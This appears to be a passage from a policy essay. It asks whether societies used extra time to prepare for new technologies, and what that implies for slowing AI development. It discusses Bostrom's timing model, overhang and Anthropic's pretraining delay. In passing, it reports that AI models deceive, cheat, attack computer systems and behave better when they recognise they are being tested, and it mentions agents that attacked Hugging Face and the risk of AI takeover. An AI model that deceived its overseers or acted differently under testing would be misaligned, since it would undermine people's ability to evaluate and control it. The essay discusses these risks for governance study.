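**A focusing event** explains only some of the cases. The ozone hole, Dolly the cloned sheep and the gene-edited twins all moved governments to act. But people wrote good rules or standards for recombinant DNA, encryption and nanotubes without any visible harm. And when the war in Ukraine showed what autonomous drones could do, armies responded by wanting more of them. A sudden event seems mainly to affect when people act. What they do then depends on what they have ready, such as the 1985 Vienna Convention in the case of ozone.

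Profit from a substitute can spread a technical protection very quickly, but it explains little about where laws come from. DuPont expected to earn more from CFC replacements than from CFCs, and the companies that supplied the old encryption could supply the new kind. In AI, developers quickly adopted training from human feedback because it made their models easier to sell. But recombinant DNA and cloning were regulated even though nobody stood to make money from a replacement, and a trade association fought the EU's classification of nanotubes even though manufacturers could have switched to shorter ones.

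Having few actors explains only some of the cases. A handful of CFC producers and a small community of molecular biologists could each reach an agreement among themselves. Geoengineering had a tiny research community and almost no industry for decades, yet it got no such agreement. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they turned down a pause in 2023. When a decision needs everyone's consent, having few important actors can hurt, because each refusal has more effect. Encryption doesn't fit the pattern either, since millions of organisations have to replace theirs, although the part that a few browser companies control moved first.

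**An authority with a task and a date** is the factor that best fits the successes. NIH had a conference to prepare for and then guidelines to write, and NIST ran a competition in rounds. Within geoengineering, governments got furthest on ocean fertilisation, where they already had a treaty body. The main exceptions are the weapons talks, which had a mandate and a 2026 deadline, and the European standards bodies for AI, which missed two deadlines. The weapons negotiators needed unanimous consent, and the standards bodies could miss a date without much consequence. By contrast, NIH could withhold a grant, and NIST could publish a standard without asking another government.

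Adding "and the power to decide" makes this explanation fit the cases better but also makes it nearly circular, since it then amounts to saying that people act when somebody can make them. One way to avoid the circularity is to check whether the authority existed before the problem. NIH, NIST, the UN Environment Programme and the treaties on ocean dumping all predated the problems they were used to address. No comparable body existed for the stratosphere, and the members of the weapons convention had given each other a veto long before anyone worried about autonomous drones.

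**It helps to have a way to check whether a solution works.** Cryptographers could attack a proposed code, toxicologists could compare long and short fibres in mice, and atmospheric scientists could measure chlorine. But nobody can test solar geoengineering at full scale without doing it, and nobody can tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved the strike. Cloning doesn't fit this pattern, because a parliament can ban something without first proving that the ban will work. Checks therefore help explain who developed good technical protection, but they matter much less for legislation.

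Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, and found that physical things are far easier to govern than information. This may also help explain why some societies used the extra time and others did not. Nuclear weapons are his best example. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, later gave them up. CFCs, which are also physical, fit this pattern. Quantum-safe encryption is pure information and went well, but its designers wanted to spread it, which is much easier than keeping information from people.

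Each of the five explanations is an advantage that a case can have or lack, so there are 32 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them. The advantages also tend to occur together. Ozone had nearly all of them and autonomous weapons had almost none, so neither case can show which one mattered most. The best supported explanations are an existing authority with power to decide and, where the answer is technical, a way to test solutions, but the evidence is not enough to estimate how much either mattered.

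### Why preparation is undersupplied

Preparing for a danger costs money now, and a politician who does it well may have nothing to show for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward it anyway. They collected election results, federal spending and disaster damage for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. Then they estimated this equation:

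vote share = county + year + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

Vote share is the percentage won by the president's party. Damage and spending cover the three years before the election and are measured as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so that zero spending counts as zero. The county term removes permanent differences between counties, and the year term removes national conditions. The model therefore measures whether a county votes differently when its own spending changes.

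In their fuller version of the equation, b was 0.454, and c was −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gained the president's party about three-quarters of a percentage point:

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77

That comes to roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending earned no votes, though it reduced damage. A 1% increase cost $6.7 million and reduced damage over the next election cycle by 0.105% of $47 billion, or $49.4 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 within one cycle, and about $15 including later years. Given the margin of error on the 0.105%, the saving in the first cycle could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13 per dollar, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project may be less valuable than the average one. But from 1985 to 2004 the government spent $3.05 billion a year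 on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, and it is hard to believe that this was the right balance.

Impatience doesn't seem to explain why voters ignore preparedness spending. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, and voters ignored even the preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Another plausible reason, which Healy and Malhotra could not test, is that nobody can see the damage a flood barrier prevented. Lead time is hard to judge for the same reason, since nobody can see what would have happened without it.

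A disaster can change voters' priorities for a while. Experts called flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters, including many who lived nowhere near the valley, approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Concern faded in New Orleans, however. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairs to levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop is too large for the wording to explain all of it.

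Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would give prevention priority over relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

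Both findings can be true, because Healy and Malhotra measured what voters reward, while Gilens and colleagues asked what voters want. People may want flood barriers but never hear who built them, since news coverage concentrates on rescue efforts. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparation. Politicians may therefore neglect preparation partly because they misjudge the public, and publicising preparation better might help.

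New technologies are probably harder for societies to prepare for than floods, because voters have seen floods but few can picture the failure of public-key encryption. This may help explain why NIST, an unelected body, did most of the preparation for that failure.

Research funding also goes mostly to developing technologies rather than studying their hazards. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), about 3% of the EU's €28.5 billion in public research funding for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades went to studying possible hazards. A similar share of the American nanotechnology programme's funding went to responsible development. One general reason, according to the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), is that the costs of prevention are tangible, clearly allocated and often immediate, while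 the costs of inaction are diffuse and come later.

A society that does too little before it has a regulator can become too cautious once it has one. Korzekwa notes that regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them to account for blocking something good. NIH avoided excessive caution with recombinant DNA by including a procedure for loosening its own rules.

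### Larger collections of cases

Eight cases are few, and other researchers have collected more. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, asked specialists to write histories of hazards such as asbestos, leaded petrol and mad cow disease, and published them in two volumes. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the 2001 volume, found that the gap between a specific warning and effective action was often years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. One example is climate change, for which Grassl and Metz's *Climate change* dates the first credible warning to 1897.

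Often the information existed but did not reach the people making decisions, or they discounted it. In Britain, a government committee warned in the 1960s about antibiotic resistance from drugs given to farm animals, but researchers did not follow up until the 1990s. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 and reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence for certain dangers, but in some cases nobody was looking for any. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and it eventually found that they did.

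Extra time can even make the evidence worse. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the industry kept a near monopoly on research into its effects until the 1970s. For almost half a century, the companies selling leaded petrol controlled most of what regulators learned about its dangers.

Across both volumes, the agency counts only five of 34 case studies as precautionary action, among them France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho. In a few other cases, governments acted quickly once there were identifiable victims. For vinyl chloride, the pesticide DBCP and the drug DES, four to seven cases of rare cancers or reduced sperm counts were enough to prompt action. This supports the importance of focusing events, but in these cases governments acted only after people had been hurt.

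To see whether quick action produces many pointless rules, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they accepted only four as genuine: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the science was still unsettled. In other cases, no government had regulated anything. The swine flu measures caused some deaths, so false alarms can do harm.

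The figure of four includes only cases where a government acted and scientists later had high confidence that the risk was absent. Under this strict definition, a costly rule against something that is probably harmless doesn't count while researchers still disagree. The first NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA would nearly meet the definition. Hansen and Tickner show that critics often call something a false alarm too soon, but four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautionary rules turn out to be mistaken.

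Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases of restraint, in which people delayed or gave up technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. Governments started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built.

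Many of Maas's examples involve no preparation. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and nobody used that time to make sawmills safer. Maas admits that the reasons for restraint are often hard to establish, and some abandoned projects may have been too expensive. His list is good evidence that technologies are less inevitable than they seem, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone used the delay.

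AI Impacts, a research group, studied restraint more closely in geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa, summarising work by Jeffrey Heninger, thinks much of the restraint came from social norms, especially where enforceable rules backed them up. A drug company that infected volunteers against medical ethics would risk its reputation as well as a fine. Norms also vary by country, which is why France accepted nuclear power and Italy banned it. Scientists have the most influence early on, when the public and politicians look to them to judge what is acceptable.

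Korzekwa mainly questions whether anyone was really tempted to break the norm. Faster Covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but the companies making them may not have earned much more. If nobody could collect the benefits of breaking the norm, it may not have prevented much. The same doubt applies to cloning, for which demand was always low. In the weapons talks, governments badly wanted the technology and behaved very differently.

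### How the cases were chosen

None of these collections is a random sample, so the number of successes in each mostly reflects what its compilers were looking for. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) states that most of its cases are missed warnings. The agency's editors chose the topics of this second volume with the help of advisers, including an academy concerned with occupational and environmental health. Maas looked for cases of restraint and found many.

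The eight cases here have a similar problem, because each involves a warning that people still remember. Historians would have little reason to write about an engineer who noticed a flaw in 1960 and quietly fixed it. Maas makes the same point about technologies that nobody built, which end up as footnotes, so later writers assume they would never have worked. Successes are therefore probably more common than any of these lists suggests. But forgotten warnings are missing too, including any that came before a harm whose cause nobody traced, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

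### When time was necessary and when it was sufficient

Time was necessary if the same result could not have come sooner, and sufficient if the passing of years alone would have produced it. It was most clearly necessary for knowledge and technical protection. Cryptographers needed years of attacks to expose the weaknesses in Rainbow and SIKE. Toxicologists had to let rats inhale nanotubes for most of a lifetime before they could report tumours, and governments could not have sped this up. Lawmakers needed far less time once they wanted a rule. Britain passed its cloning act in under three weeks, and the parties to the London Protocol adopted their amendment fifteen months after the iron dumping. Both could build on earlier work, so starting from scratch would have taken longer, but these cases suggest that lack of time does not explain most of the missing laws.

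No case shows that extra time was enough by itself. There was more than enough time to draft the cloning treaty and rules on geoengineering and autonomous weapons. Nuclear power grew very slowly for decades. American utilities finished no nuclear plant begun after 1978 until 2023, and new plants still use basic reactor types from before 1970. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that most of the historical evidence on halted technologies concerns pauses of about fifty years, and that successful bans took a concerted effort.

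Korzekwa thinks the slowdown itself is part of the reason. With few plants under construction and little room for small experiments with new designs, engineers lost much of their chance to learn to build reactors more cheaply and safely. Slowing a technology can therefore also slow the work that the extra time was supposed to allow.

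## What the record implies for the argument that slower AI progress is safer

The nuclear example is awkward for people who want AI to progress more slowly, because most of them want the extra time for safety research. Their argument has four steps:

1. Slower progress leaves more years before AI becomes seriously dangerous.
2. Researchers and governments use those years to produce better safety methods and rules.
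3. The methods and rules make a catastrophe less likely.
4. They reduce the risk by more than the slowdown itself adds.

The historical cases bear mainly on the second step of the argument, that societies will use the extra time well. People did so in some cases and not in others, and the length of the wait explained little of the difference. This weakens the argument without refuting it. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may reasonably want ten more years even if governments waste seven of them, provided that the slowdown doesn't create new dangers.

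### The case for slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complains that people who feared AI had spent years trying to design a perfectly benevolent machine and had hardly considered asking others not to build a dangerous one. She argues that restraint in developing technology is common. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Technologies also stall when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

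These examples support the first step by showing that valuable technologies can progress slowly for a long time. They give little support to the second, that societies use the extra time to prepare. The eleven years between penicillin's discovery and its development as a drug prepared nobody for it and only delayed a cure. Grace's list of restrained technologies also includes recombinant DNA, human cloning and geoengineering, for which societies prepared to very different degrees.

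In 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued that safety research takes time and that developers will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. He thinks critics who admit that this could happen but reject any serious slowdown are in effect saying "our plan is to die". He still wants technical work to continue, and he worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He mainly asks governments to set up mechanisms now that would let them slow AI down if the evidence gets worse.

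In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. An option to slow down is easier to defend than an immediate slowdown, because people would use it only when they had better evidence of danger. But someone has to prepare the inspections, legal powers and agreements in advance, and voters seldom reward this preparation.

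### The case for getting there sooner

Other people concerned about safety have preferred short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Sam Altman wrote that the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve gradually. He thought an early start would make coordination easier and leave fewer unused computer chips that could make a sudden jump in AI capabilities possible. Altman valued time too, but he wanted most of it after the first AGI, when people could learn from real systems.

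He has since moved towards supporting slower development. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society could adapt to each new level of capability (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that alignment research depends on feedback from the most capable models, which a pause would take away. She treated the years before GPT-3 as a natural experiment in which alignment researchers had plenty of time but no general-purpose system to study, and in her view they made little progress. The early theory about shutdown buttons supports her argument, but training from human feedback also dates from those years. Research was harder without access to a powerful model, but some of it was still useful.

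Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares how much good an extra effort to improve the outcome would do in three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The researchers expect the chance of avoiding an AI takeover to be higher in the later scenarios, because more people will have worked on the problem and progress after automation will probably be slower. But they estimate that if people do avoid a takeover, the future would be about 30–50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% better than in the 2045 one. They reason that earlier automation increases the danger that a few people seize extreme power, and that later automation gives China and other authoritarian states more influence.

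Their advice therefore depends on what someone can contribute. To prevent a takeover, they advise people who can do useful research or policy work now to focus on scenarios where AGI is closer to two years away, and funders to focus on those where it is closer to ten. Work on other problems, such as the concentration of power, has the most effect if AGI is more than ten years away.

Altman expected short timelines to make later progress more gradual, while Forethought expects this of long ones. Much of the disagreement comes from considering different causes of delay. If AI research takes until 2045 to automate because each improvement is hard, later improvements will probably be hard too. If it takes until 2045 because governments banned large training runs, better chips and untested ideas may have accumulated. Evidence that naturally slow progress is safer is therefore weak evidence for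 a ban.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it goes well and cures ageing. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, the launch still raises average life expectancy when

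(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life.

The more interesting question is how long to wait while safety improves. The best waiting time in the basic model is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ (1/40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

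Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then gives a wait of 9.4 years, after which the risk is about 19%. Another year of safety work would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, and deaths from other causes would cancel out that gain.

Some other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are below.

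| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The historical record matters here because a society that wastes its time removes less risk each year. Depending on how large the risk is today, that can justify a longer wait, a shorter one or none. If the risk today is 20%, reducing it by 10% a year instead of 50% shortens the best wait from 2.6 years to 8 months, and reducing it by only 1% a year removes the reason to wait. But if the risk today is 50%, reducing it by 10% a year instead of 50% makes the best wait longer, because the work is still worth doing and takes more time.

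Bostrom's exact numbers are unreliable because they depend heavily on his assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years when he discounts future benefits by 3% a year. He also leaves out future generations, though his earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if the delays make extinction less likely.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The model is still useful to people who reject his ethics, because to use it they have to state how quickly they expect safety to improve.

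### When time is worth most

A year of safety work may also reduce risk much more at one stage than at another. In a later version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety researchers make slow progress before AGI exists because they have to study weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it before deploying it widely and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk a year for the ten years before AGI. After AGI arrives, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% a year for another year.

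On these figures, the risk falls by 40% over the ten years before AGI, and the remaining risk falls by 48% over the sixteen months afterwards. Bostrom therefore advises approaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice follows almost directly from the assumed rates, which nobody has measured.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei gives a similar reason for changing his mind about a slowdown. He recalls asking of the 2023 pause proposals, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought that studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

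That account of how research has changed is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that kept building models in 2023. The same reasoning could always justify waiting for a more informative model. The period when models are informative but not yet very dangerous may also be short. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

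In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the early years suit foundations and growth, because a field's direction is easier to change then and people who learn skills or recruit colleagues early benefit for longer. He thinks work on a specific problem is usually better aimed if people do it later, when they understand the problem, because they see distant threats poorly.

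The historical cases mostly suggest that specific safety work is hard to do before the problem is well understood. The early rules for molecular assemblers were largely guesswork, and much of the reassurance about recombinant DNA came from later experiments. Cryptographers could do specific work early on defenses against quantum computers because Shor's algorithm had already defined the problem. In AI, early interpretability research was useful mainly as a foundation for later work.

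The best time to pass laws may be early, before interests form around a technology as they did during the cloning talks. A slowdown just before AGI might give alignment researchers their most productive years but come too late for an easy political agreement. Governments that want to use such a slowdown would need their legal powers in place beforehand.

### Rivals and overhang

The fourth step of the argument depends on what everyone else does during a slowdown. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example of two rival countries, in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

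If its rival is rushing, a country has reason to rush too, because doing so lowers the risk and gives it a better outcome if it survives. If its rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth it. Both countries rushing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by rushing whatever the other does.

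This makes an agreement look more achievable, but only if both governments believe the danger is real. Carlsmith notes that a government will rush anyway if it doesn't believe this. The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent, because the most powerful governments wanted the technology more than they feared it.

Even a pause that everyone observes could create an overhang of unused computing power or ideas, which would allow a sudden jump in progress when development resumes. Suppose AI would become dangerous in six years without a pause, and governments stop large training runs for three years, starting two years from now. If companies catch up at once when the pause ends, AI still becomes dangerous in year six, and society has lost three years of experience with weaker systems. If they make up only half of the lost progress, AI becomes dangerous after seven and a half years,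 so the three-year pause has delayed the danger by eighteen months.

Bostrom adds an extreme version, in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody can control them.

The best reply is that the size of an overhang depends on what the pause covers. If governments stop only the largest training runs, companies can keep buying chips and testing ideas on smaller models. If governments also limit the computing power companies use for research, fewer ideas will accumulate. Governments could also let companies resume in small steps, which would recover some of the gradual experience that the pause prevented.

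History suggests that slowing a technology can create an overhang, a build-up of knowledge or equipment that allows a sudden jump later, but doesn't always do so. Reactor designs hardly advanced while nuclear construction was slow, so no great jump followed. While governments banned the cloning of human babies, scientists continued to clone monkeys and became better at it. They also learned how to produce healthier clones, so accumulated knowledge can make a later attempt safer as well as easier. During an AI slowdown, companies would probably keep buying chips to run their existing models, which makes an overhang a more serious concern for AI than it was for reactors.

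### A worked illustration

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the share of the time that people actually use:

net benefit = years gained × yearly risk reduction × share of time used − risk added by rivals − risk added by overhang

Suppose a slowdown gains four years, and each fully used year would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. Rivals who don't slow down add 2.5 points to the risk, and the overhang adds 1.5.

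| Share of time used | Risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | −2.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | +0.8 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 4.0 | +5.6 |

The slowdown's benefits equal its harms when people use a third of the extra time, since 4 ÷ (4 × 3) = 1/3. If a verified agreement kept rivals from racing ahead, the overhang would be the only remaining harm, and the slowdown would help on balance once people used more than an eighth of the time. If rivals and the overhang together added 8 points, people would have to use more than two-thirds of it.

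Societies used more than a third of the available time in some historical cases and less in others. Governments and companies took thirteen years to get from the ozone warning to the treaty and largely wasted about five of them, so they used roughly 60% of that time. For geoengineering, most of the useful work on international rules took place in about five of thirty years, or less than 20%. These figures are crude because they measure years of activity rather than how much safety it produced. But they vary enough that nobody can assume a slowdown in AI would pass the one-third test.

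The terms of the formula also affect one another. A strict ban on large models may gain more years but make each year less productive, since alignment researchers would have to work on older systems. A slowdown with large budgets for safety research and a regulator ready to act would probably raise both the yearly reduction and the share used.

### How far the cases resemble AI

All this assumes that the earlier cases are a fair guide to AI. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled comparable problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make a historical case informative. The matches below between cases and features are judgement calls.

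| Feature of AGI | Cases that share it | Cases that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time | Encryption, embryo editing | Carbon nanotubes, already on sale |
| The world has very little experience with it | Recombinant DNA, geoengineering | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
| A good outcome may need difficult global coordination | Ozone, geoengineering, autonomous weapons | Encryption |
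| Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Encryption, ozone substitutes | A ban on human cloning |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it | Encryption and ozone, in part | Autonomous weapons |
| Failure would be a global disaster, success a global benefit | Ozone, geoengineering | Human cloning, carbon nanotubes |

None of the cases has all six features. Ozone is one of the closest, and it went fairly well, but the main CFC producer stood to profit from substitutes. AI companies have no substitute that would earn them more than AI.

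Sinick's own cases were mostly different. He thought climate change offered limited insight because its worst effects fall on poor countries rather than on policy-makers. The 2008 financial crisis worried him more because it hurt many powerful people, who still failed to prevent it. No existing agency had been responsible for some of the risks, which fits the finding that people did best where an authority with the power to act already existed. MIRI called these results initial and drew no confident conclusion from them.

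The fifth feature is doubtful even for AI. Policy-makers who believe an AI disaster could kill them have a strong reason to prevent it, but President Trump has dismissed the warnings.

AI also differs from the historical cases in ways the list leaves out. Researchers can use AI itself to study alignment, which could make the final years unusually productive. AI can also speed up its own development, which could leave very few of those years. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to how governments and companies behave than to how much a year of research will improve safety.

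### Anthropic's six weeks

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that companies had to use the extra time for serious preventative controls. Anthropic has since said how it plans to use a delay.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing a delay of at least six weeks, primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run a copy.) He says that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the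 company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment and related problems.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Both descriptions can be right, because the delay is a real commercial sacrifice for Anthropic, but the company has not stopped its other research, so its staff can keep developing better methods while the training run is on hold.

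A company can delay a model by six weeks and hardly change when AI becomes dangerous, so the first step of the argument is less obvious than it looks.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Forecasters have estimated how much time these waits would gain if companies kept to them the whole time AI was taking over AI research.

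| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sources used the same group's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

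None of these measures would gain the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Amodei and his critics also disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so they want an immediate pause in AI research and negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.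 Their estimate fits the record of how long technical protection can take, though alignment researchers with capable AI assistants may work faster than cryptographers did.

Counting only the days gained probably undervalues Anthropic's decision. Moving 100 people to safety work raises the yearly risk reduction in the formula above, and if they stay, that increase could matter far more than the two or three days gained. The delay also gives them six weeks to protect this model before its training starts.

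Outsiders may be able to check whether Anthropic uses the time well. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent specialists who have roughly the same access as employees. They could assess how its security and alignment changed between November and January. But unlike NIH, they have no funding to withhold. For now the company decides when to resume, though Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block a training run if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
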